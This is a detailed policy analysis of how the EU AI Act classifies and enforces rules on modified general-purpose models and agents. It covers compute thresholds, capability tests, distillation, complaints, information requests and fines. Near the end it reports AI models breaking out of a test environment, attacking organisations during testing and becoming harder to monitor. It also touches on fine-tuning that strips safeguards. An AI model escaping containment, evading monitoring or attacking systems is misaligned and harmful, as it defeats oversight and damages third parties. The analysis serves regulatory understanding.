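Whether the office agent is high-risk depends partly on how the firm markets it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out general principles for judging a system's intended purpose. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft in effect treats a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system as having high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and coherently excludes them. Paul, Weiss adds that a blanket ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's other materials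 make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

If the firm advertises the agent for every department, including human resources, it would probably have to document the training from December 2027. It would not have to document the same training if its manuals, marketing and contracts consistently exclude recruitment and the other Annex III uses.

Customers may still use the agent for recruitment even if the firm has excluded that use. A customer that deliberately sets the agent up to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The customer would then need to describe training it knows nothing about. Under Article 25(2), the firm could refuse to help, but Schnurr considers it unclear whether the firm might still have to cooperate under Article 25(4).

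The outcome is less clear if HR staff only ask the agent to summarise CVs, or if the agent starts ranking candidates by itself after someone tells it to fill a vacancy. Schnurr says Article 25 is poorly suited to cases where a system's purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That helps classify the system but doesn't settle whether the modifying firm or its customer is responsible.

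The recruitment agent is much easier to classify because Annex III covers recruitment. Some preparatory tasks are excepted, but Mayer Brown says that a system that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation does not qualify under the draft. A ranked shortlist is both a recommendation and an evaluation. The firm also could not avoid the rules by dividing the work into harmless steps, because the Commission would assess an agentic system as a whole, according to Paul, Weiss.

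From 2 December 2027, the firm would have to describe the 1% training run in the recruitment agent's technical documentation. It would carry out the conformity assessment itself, so the agent could go on sale without any outside body having read the description.

The table shows what each group would have to learn about the two products once the high-risk rules apply, assuming the firm has properly excluded high-risk uses of the office agent.

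| Who | Office agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Nothing by default | Nothing by default |
| National authorities | Nothing about the training by default | The training method, reward and compute, if they request the technical documentation |
| Original developer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Customer | Nothing about the training | Capabilities, limitations and oversight measures, but not necessarily the training method |
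| People the agent contacts | That it is artificial and for whom it acts | The same, and that the employer is using a high-risk system to help make the decision |

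## Whether compute is the right test for added autonomy

The firm with the office and recruitment agents used 1% of the original compute, so it had no duties as a model provider. That result makes sense if a small amount of training can change a model only slightly. But if it can turn a chatbot into a capable agent, the one-third criterion will miss many important changes.

### Why the Commission counts compute

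The European Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) reports that the Commission chose compute anyway because general-purpose models have too many abilities and uses to list precisely. Compute is a single number that a modifier can estimate when reserving GPUs, before there is a trained model to test. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue more generally that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks.

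The other simple measures, such as data volume and money spent, look worse. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute for now. It argues that the volume of data is a poor guide to its quality, that money spent is even further removed from capability, and that providers already have to track compute to calculate their energy use.

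The Commission also wanted a high threshold so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without excessive burden, according to its FAQ. No authority could usefully read documentation for all the modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The model repository Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 of them at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

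How well the threshold protects small firms depends on the model they start from. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $100 million, or $1 for every 10^18 FLOP. At that price, a third of the compute used to train the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples costs $1.2 million, while a third of 10^23 FLOP costs $33,000. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because the chips are idle so much of the time, but many start-ups could still afford the smaller run.

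Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to find models that deserve further scrutiny. Modifiers below the one-third compute threshold usually get no further scrutiny, so the Commission has no routine way to discover that the compute test has misclassified one.

### How much training a large change needs

Pistillo and Villalobos offer a good defence of ignoring small training runs. They cite studies in which fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and mostly strengthened mechanisms it already had. They then estimate how much extra training produces a detectable general improvement, using data from the research behind the Chinchilla language model. That research compared models trained with different amounts of compute by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. In the formula they use, loss falls slowly as compute rises:

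loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

The measured loss varies by about 1% from chance alone, so a 2% fall is treated as the smallest reliable improvement. Achieving it requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, so the modifier must add 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%. By the same formula, adding a third of the original compute lowers the loss by about 4%.

One third is therefore a defensible, if generous, threshold for general improvement. But the formula describes more training of the same general kind. A model that learns to rerun its tests after every edit may predict ordinary text no better than before.

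The fine-tuning experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected are less reassuring. They compare three families of fine-tuned models with their base models. Two families learned to follow instructions and the third learned mathematics. Fine-tuning always took less than 10% of the training compute, yet it could improve test scores significantly, particularly on narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

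These experiments did not test long tasks with tools, and in the agentic runs described earlier, more compute did not always bring a larger gain. DeepSWE gained 19 points on one benchmark with at most 0.1% of the original compute, while Composer 2 gained 14 points on another with about 300%. Because the models and benchmarks were different, this comparison can't show how ability grows with compute. It does show that training with a tiny share of the original compute can still produce a sizeable change.

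A controlled experiment could give better evidence. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out a protocol for one. Researchers choose one training method, vary the quantities that describe it, apply it to several models and measure how much each model's abilities change. They then check which quantities predict the change.

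Researchers might give five open-weight models agentic training on the same tasks, using 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 33% of each model's original training compute, and measure the longest job each version can finish unaided. If most of the gain came in the first 1%, the one-third criterion would be a poor test of autonomy. If the gain kept growing steadily up to 33%, the Commission would have good evidence for its approach.

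Whether compute is the right test may well depend on the training method, because some methods achieve more with the same compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that removing an ability is much easier than adding one, so compute is a particularly poor guide to whether fine-tuning has removed a model's safeguards, a risk that Williams and colleagues warn about.

The Commission can reply that its criterion is only indicative and that a significant change counts however little compute it took. Endal and colleagues say the AI Office acknowledged after its consultation that the threshold may miss such changes. But a firm that reads in the FAQ that only modifications above one third matter has little reason to test whether one that used less compute changed the model significantly.

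### Autonomy without training

A company can also build an agent without training a model. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks, insurers and private equity firms build agents for work such as investment research and due diligence. The platform links prompts together, retrieves documents and turns requests into database queries, all with existing models and no added training compute. After taking legal advice, Unique AI concluded that it was not modifying a general-purpose model and that the model duties stayed with the original providers.

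Zero is arguably the right answer, because the question is whether the *model* has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise treat tools and the software around a model as part of the system, although they count training a model to use tools as fine-tuning. The rules for systems should cover changes outside the model.

But those rules don't fit agents very well. Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act has few substantive provisions on general-purpose systems and no category like systemic risk to identify the agents of greatest concern. Much of the risk also depends on the customer, who sets the agent's goals, permissions and environment. Even a perfect test for modified models wouldn't close this gap, so the gap is a good reason to improve the rules for systems but a weak reason to change the test for models.

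Running a model for longer can also replace training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute to answer a request can achieve as much as training with about 100 times more compute. They propose adding this equivalent training compute to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then count as a 10^26 FLOP model if it used 1,000 times the usual compute for each request.

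That proposal would cover agents, but also almost everything else. By its formula, the normal amount of compute for the 30-billion-parameter model is about 1.9×10^11 FLOP. A thousand times that is enough for only about 3,000 tokens, roughly one long answer, while the rollouts in the earlier example ran to 60,000. The rule would need a much higher baseline to separate agents from chatbots. Someone would also have to monitor how customers use the model after its release, which is especially hard once they have downloaded it.

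### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model. It can save a great deal of compute because the student doesn't have to learn everything from scratch. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled language models matched conventionally trained ones with 60% less compute.

Reinforcement learning experiments are closer to agentic training, and some found larger reductions in training. In one, a student agent learned from several expert agents, each trained for a particular task. It needed about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and it eventually exceeded that agent's final score by 42%. In another, researchers reused earlier agents and needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match them, or 2 to 5 times less to surpass them.

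These experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and the savings may not carry over to today's agents. DeepSWE's developers, for instance, got no improvement from reinforcement learning after training their model on Claude's transcripts. But a firm that does achieve a tenfold saving could use 4% of the original compute to get a result that would otherwise take 40%.

The Commission's cumulative figure counts the compute that generated private training data but not the compute that trained the teacher model. The industry paper would exclude the compute for generated data too, arguing that companies can't isolate the compute behind the portion they finally use. That may be true of a huge pre-training dataset, but the argument is less convincing for rollouts, because the training software has to track which ones it uses.

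Meyers and colleagues add that a small model distilled from a systemic-risk model probably inherits some of that model's risks, even if its own compute is well below 10^25 FLOP.

### Several firms, and larger original models

As shown earlier, several firms can each stay below the one-third threshold and together add more compute than the original developer used. Orrick notes that the Guidelines don't even settle whether one firm's successive changes count together.

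Deliberate splitting is probably a minor problem, because a firm that divides the work among contractors is still the modifier. The harder case is a chain of unrelated firms that each improve an open-weight model in good faith. The industry paper's objection to adding up their compute is that the duties could then fall on a small firm that made only a minor change.

The relative threshold has a different problem, because it rises with the compute used to train the original model. If that model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier can add up to 10^26 FLOP without meeting the criterion. That is ten times the total at which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Williams and colleagues say that modifying a highly capable model may carry greater risk, so the threshold allows the largest unreported changes where the risk may be greatest.

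The European Commission (2025) cites the number of parameters to justify the relative threshold, but the original compute also depends on how much data the developer used. Suppose two developers each train a 30-billion-parameter model, one on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. The same agentic training run would use the same compute on either model, but the limit would be 1.2×10^23 FLOP for the first and 1.2×10^24 FLOP for the second.

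The scaling formula partly supports the Commission's compute test. A given percentage increase in compute lowers loss by a fixed percentage, so a model with more training behind it needs more extra training to improve noticeably. In agentic training, a better-trained model may need less, because it succeeds more often from the start and reinforcement learning builds on those successes.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed compute threshold instead. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning would have created a new regulated model if it used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, and if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The compute threshold would have been close to one third of the original's training compute for a model just above 10^26 FLOP, and a tenth for one trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. The Commission could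 combine the two approaches by keeping the one-third threshold but capping it at a fixed amount of compute for the largest models. This would catch more of the biggest modifications but do nothing about agentic training that uses little compute.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the modified model with the original directly. They describe two ways to do this, and prefer the first.

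The first gives each model a capability profile, with a level for each of four broad areas. Sun and colleagues list these as attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

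C is the original model's level in each area and C′ is the modified model's. If training raises reasoning by 0.8 and comprehension by 0.2 and changes nothing else, the distance is 1.0. If a second firm then raises reasoning by another 0.5, the distance from the original is 1.5. Distances add up as long as successive changes go in the same direction, which would be useful when several firms modify a model in turn.

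The measure also counts losses in capability, so a firm that accidentally badly damaged its model's reasoning could cross the threshold without improving the model in any way.

The second method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. It uses a score called CAPA, which adjusts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

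A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree only as much as two independent models of the same accuracy would. If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.6, the score is 0.5. A low score would suggest that training had produced a distinct model.

Neither method is well suited to agentic training. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that capability profiles are unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks, and the repair model may be one of these. CAPA can pick up narrower changes, but it works best with multiple-choice questions, and a 200-turn repair job has no list of possible answers. A model's tendency to carry on instead of asking for help is a "propensity" in Pacchiardi and colleagues' terms. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work.

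A more direct test would give the original and modified models the same tools, time limit and set of long tasks, then compare how many tasks each finishes and how often each asks for help. Keeping the tools the same would separate the effect of training from that of the surrounding software. The modifier would pay for the test, but a firm that trains agents has to run much the same comparison to find out whether its training worked. This looks like the best way to decide whether agentic training has changed a model significantly.

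Comparing the two models' performance on tasks also has drawbacks. A firm learns the result only after training, so it can't plan for its duties in advance as it can with compute. It might also choose easy tasks on which both models do well, then advertise its gains on harder ones. The AI Office would need to specify the tasks and replace them as models improve. Someone would also have to decide how large a change must be to count as significant, which Pacchiardi and colleagues treat as a policy choice and leave open.

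The industry paper proposes an optional capability test with six categories: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, long texts, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. A modification to a systemic-risk model would count as insignificant if the modified model scored no higher than the original in a majority of them. The repair firm could greatly improve autonomy and software engineering, leave the other four unchanged, and its modification would still count as insignificant. To catch agentic training, the test would have to treat a large gain in autonomy as enough by itself to make a modification significant.

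### Changing the compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute as the test but adjust the thresholds. They proposed their 15% line for President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Fine-tuning above that line, in one run or several, would have counted towards the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They also suggested that developners notify the authorities when they cross 15%, as providers of systemic-risk models in the EU do when they reach 10^25 FLOP.

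If the Commission set the limit at 15% of the original compute instead of one third, the repair firm's earlier run would exceed it however the compute was counted, since the updates alone took 20%. INTELLECT-3, at roughly 8%, would probably stay below the limit, and DeepSWE would be far below it. The lower limit would therefore cover more of the large training runs but still exclude the small ones.

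They suggest two fixes for distillation. A student model could face the same rules as its teacher whenever the teacher is above the threshold, or the threshold for distilled models could fall tenfold, which would put the EU's systemic-risk threshold for them at 10^24 FLOP. They counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above that level at the end of 2024, but the number must be higher now.

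A tenfold reduction for modifiers would lower the one-third threshold to about 3%. A run the size of INTELLECT-3's would then exceed it if the run relied on a teacher model. The modifier would have to record which models produced its training data, and the AI Office would have to decide how much data from other models makes a model "distilled". A handful of example solutions shouldn't lower the threshold tenfold. DeepSWE would still fall outside the rule, because its compute was too low and the released model learned from its own attempts.

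### Putting the duty elsewhere

Williams and colleagues set out three policy options for assigning responsibility for modifications. Regulators could place duties directly on modifiers, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. They could require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by building in safeguards or limiting what others may change. Or they could explain how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance, without adding new rules.

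They recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in the rules for original developers. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for most fine-tuning, because a few large developers can afford tests that thousands of small firms can't. For agentic training, however, the original developer would have to pay to test changes that others make, and might respond by keeping its weights private.

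Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon, Microsoft and others, criticise compute thresholds in general. They say that companies and officials end up arguing about the proxy instead of the risk, and that some companies will spend money to game it. They suggest that the number of users would be easier to measure, harder to manipulate and equally applicable to any technology.

The number of users is some guide to how many people a faulty agent could harm, but it doesn't show whether a modifier made the model more autonomous. A new agent also has no users on the day of its release. A popular chatbot given a slightly friendlier tone would meet a test based on user numbers long before a powerful agent with 50 corporate customers.

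Meyers and colleagues also expect compute to matter less for systemic-risk models as the AI Office gains experience, since there are few enough providers for it to examine each one. That is plausible for the largest developers, but much less so for tens of thousands of modified models, where the AI Office will need a quick way to decide which ones to examine.

| Test | What would be measured | Who would pay | Would it catch agentic training? |
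|---|---|---|---|
| One-third criterion | Added compute | The modifier, at little cost | Only the largest runs |
| 15% line | Added compute | The modifier, at little cost | More large runs, but not cheap ones |
| Tenfold reduction for distillation | Added compute and use of a teacher model | The modifier | Some medium-sized runs |
| Capability profile | Levels in four broad areas | The modifier | Only if general abilities also change |
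| CAPA | Similarity of individual answers | The modifier | Unreliably |
| Long tasks before and after | Jobs finished unaided with the same tools | The modifier, which probably runs similar tests already | Yes, if the tasks are suitable |
| Duties on the original developer | What others could turn the model into | The original developer | Partly, and only in advance |
| Number of users | Reach | The seller of the product | No |

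### What lower thresholds would cost small and open developers

Small firms have good reasons to oppose a lower threshold. Williams and colleagues accept that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately and that the same rules won't suit every modifier. A large company can ask its lawyers whether a 5% training run creates duties, while a team of four may abandon the run or keep the product out of the EU. A lower threshold would also require many more firms to calculate their compute carefully, including some that turn out to have no duties.

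A lower threshold could also discourage useful work. The industry paper warns that a developer just below a threshold might avoid a minor safety improvement because the extra training would take it over. That risk exists at any threshold, but more firms would face it at a lower one. Training an agent to stop and ask for permission also uses compute, so it would count toward the threshold.

The burden of compliance is easy to exaggerate for ordinary models, though. Endal and colleagues, who advise or run companies that build on AI, call the duties manageable because the duties cover only the modification and companies mostly need the same records for other purposes. A firm that can't describe its own reward and training tasks will have trouble improving its product anyway. The burden is much heavier if the original model is a systemic-risk model.

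Open-source developers who qualify for the exemption can also object that a lower threshold would give them new paperwork about data without revealing how they had trained the model to act. By contrast, the developer of a closed agent built on an ordinary model would have to describe that training in a document the AI Office could request.

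## How the AI Office can find and question a modifier

The AI Office can ask for a modifier's documentation only if it knows the modifier exists. Each firm applies the one-third criterion to itself, and unlike a systemic-risk provider, a firm whose ordinary model exceeds the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone. If the firm miscalculates or never does the calculation, the AI Office receives nothing that would show the mistake.

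The training is not conspicuous either. For the 30-billion-parameter model, a run above a third is an ordinary expense for a well-funded start-up.

### How a case could come to light

Companies' own announcements are the easiest source. An official who read that Cursor supplied 85% of Composer 2.5's compute could quickly work out that the company was far above the one-third threshold. Model pages on Hugging Face often name the original model, so the AI Office could search for modified versions automatically. But those pages seldom give compute figures, and a firm that sells a closed agent may not publish a page.

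A missing training summary is a weaker clue. Every provider must publish one, but most companies that fine-tune a model are not providers, so its absence means little until someone can roughly estimate the ratio of the compute used for the modification to the compute used to train the original model.

Article 89(2) of the Act gives companies that build systems on a general-purpose model the right to complain if they believe the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) calls for a signed form with the complainant's name, its reasons, and enough information to assess the alleged breach. The accounting company that builds on the repair model could complain if the repair firm never explained the model's limitations. It might hesitate because it depends on the repair firm for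 its product, and the repair firm can see the file when it defends itself, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out.

Customers who only use the finished repair agent cannot use this channel, because they build nothing on the model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to anyone but does not cover infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A customer or competitor could still write to the AI Office informally.

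The general tool might still expose a modifier indirectly. It covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, including most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. According to PPC Land, the Office can now inspect these systems and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Suppose someone complains that the repair agent does not identify itself as AI. The AI Office handles the complaint if the firm is the provider of the modified model, but a national authority normally handles it if the firm is only a system provider. Officials would therefore have to ask how much the firm changed the model.

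The scientific panel can send alerts about systemic risks and, under Article 91(3), ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Its experts may well notice an unusually capable agent before officials do, but they are less likely to look for an ordinary model with missing paperwork.

Whistleblowers are the AI Office's best hope when the ratio is near a third and the firm has published nothing, because only insiders know how long the GPUs ran. The Office's whistleblower tool lets people who work with model providers report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The engineer who ran the training could send the logs, but would have to know about the one-third criterion and think missing documentation was worth reporting. The engineer may not think so, because the European Commission describes the tool as a channel for violations that could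 endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical compliance dialogues as the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes those powers as designed to escalate in sequence.

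The first is the request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. For a modifier, that would include the compute calculation and the logs behind it. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

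The Act allows fines for not answering a request, but the article does not require the request to warn of them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate systemic-risk models to investigate their risks (the European Commission's *Article 92* page). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets the procedural rules, lets the office request the weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The office can also make the provider switch off logging, which is useful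 for testing agents because a firm that could see the test tasks could train on them.

An evaluation cannot show how much compute a modifier used, but if the original model is open-weight, officials could compare it with the modified model on long tasks themselves. If the firm used far less than a third of the original model's training compute, this comparison could still show a significant change that the FLOP count does not reflect.

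Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate risks, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If a modifier has only failed to write its documentation, the proportionate measure is to require it to do so. Withdrawal works much better against a hosted agent than against published weights. In urgent cases the Commission can block a model before it opens proceedings for a fine, but only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an infringement is apparent at first sight.

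The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, which includes nearly every start-up. For a repair firm with €20 million in turnover, that is three quarters of a year's sales. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists no lower maximum for small companies, although the Commission must consider proportionality and the gravity and duration of the infringement.

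The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This should protect a firm that misjudged its ratio for a good reason, such as uncertainty over whether to count rollouts. A firm that left them out, wrote down why and asked the AI Office about it was hardly negligent, though it might still have to produce the documents.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the firm its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be at most 50 pages, plus annexes. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

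### When a company denies that it is a provider

Article 91 allows the Commission to question "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Article 101 allows it to fine providers. A firm that says its ratio is 0.2 could reply that it is not a provider and does not have to answer, but the Commission may be unable to check the ratio without the firm's answers.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can question a large online platform and other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. Article 91 of the AI Act has no such extension. A firm could reasonably argue that legislators could have included the wider power in Article 91 but chose not to, and that a duty backed by fines should not rest on a broad reading.

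But a company's status as a provider depends on what it did to the model. If a company could avoid questions by denying that it is a provider, Article 91 would fail in the cases where the Commission most needs it. Checking compliance with the Act also has to start with whether its duties apply to the company. The better view is that the Commission can send a request when it has concrete grounds to believe that a company is a provider, such as the company's own statement about its compute. A request would be much harder to defend if the Commission had picked a firm only because it fine-tunes models and hoped to find something.

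Refusing would still be risky. A fine for refusing could not stand if the Court agreed that the firm was not a provider, but otherwise the firm would have committed two infringements, one by lacking the documentation and one by refusing. A firm far below the one-third threshold has little to gain from refusing, since it could send a short calculation and state that it does not accept provider status. The Commission has to keep trade secrets in the reply confidential.

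The Commission can get some of this information elsewhere. The original developer is usually a provider, and its technical documentation should contain the original training compute, unless the open-source exemption applies. The company that rented out the GPUs knows how many hours the modifier bought, but Article 91 does not cover it merely because it sells computing time. A modifier outside the EU is even harder to reach, because if it thinks it is not a provider, it will not have appointed an EU representative to answer on its behalf.

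### Records that would prove the ratio

The firm needs evidence for both halves of the fraction, and most of it exists only while the training is running. A useful file would contain:

- the exact version of the original model, its developer's figures for parameters and training tokens, and the estimate made from them;
- the type and number of chips, their hours, their precision and their measured utilisation, with generation and updates kept apart;
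- the number of tokens in the updates, in the rollouts used and in the rollouts discarded, and how long the rollouts were;
- each run left out of the count, with evidence that neither its weights nor its data carried over;
- a running total for all training rounds;
- test results for the original and modified models with the same tools.

For a small run, one invoice is enough to show that the modifier stayed under the limit. Even at full speed, DeepSWE's GPUs would have reached only about 1.4% of the limit for that model. An invoice would not be enough for the repair firm, because its 5,000 GPUs at full speed could have performed 9×10^24 FLOP in 21 days, more than seven times its limit. The firm therefore has to prove how far below full speed the chips ran. An official can check the firm's figure independently with a token count, and should be suspicious if the two results differ widely.

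The firm does not need to store every rollout to show this. At roughly four bytes per token, its 12 trillion rollout tokens would fill about 50 terabytes. Counts that the training software logged at the time should be enough, perhaps with a sample of the rollouts.

The modifier should keep the file for a long time. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if the infringement is continuing, that period starts only when it stops. Selling an undocumented model is probably a continuing infringement, so the five years may not begin until the modifier takes the model off the market or completes the documentation. A request for information restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total.

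It is unclear whether anyone could check such a file. Uuk describes a November open letter from several AI policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. An ordinary modifier does not even submit a declaration that could be verified.

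### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August, the AI Office sent formal requests titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients but told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission sent no request to others because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

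It also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. If any modifier has received a formal request, it was most likely in this group, because a modifier that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute must also publish a summary.

The next requests concerned accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models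 are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research. A modifier whose agent escaped during training could make the same argument, and could also argue that it was not a provider.

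None of these accounts mentions a request, complaint or decision about a downstream modifier. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, since the Commission has not named most of the companies it questioned and handles complaints confidentially. But no publicly known case yet shows how the AI Office counts rollouts or answers a company that denies being a provider.

The AI Office also has few people to look for modifiers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Examining just the modified Llama models that Hugging Face listed at the end of 2024 would mean more than 2,000 models per person. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but a team of this size will spend most of its time on the largest developers.

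Finding the biggest modifiers doesn't have to take many staff, though. The copyright requests show that the AI Office can question 30 companies at once. It could send an informal letter to every company that announces a large training run on someone else's model, asking for both compute figures in the ratio and how the company calculated them.
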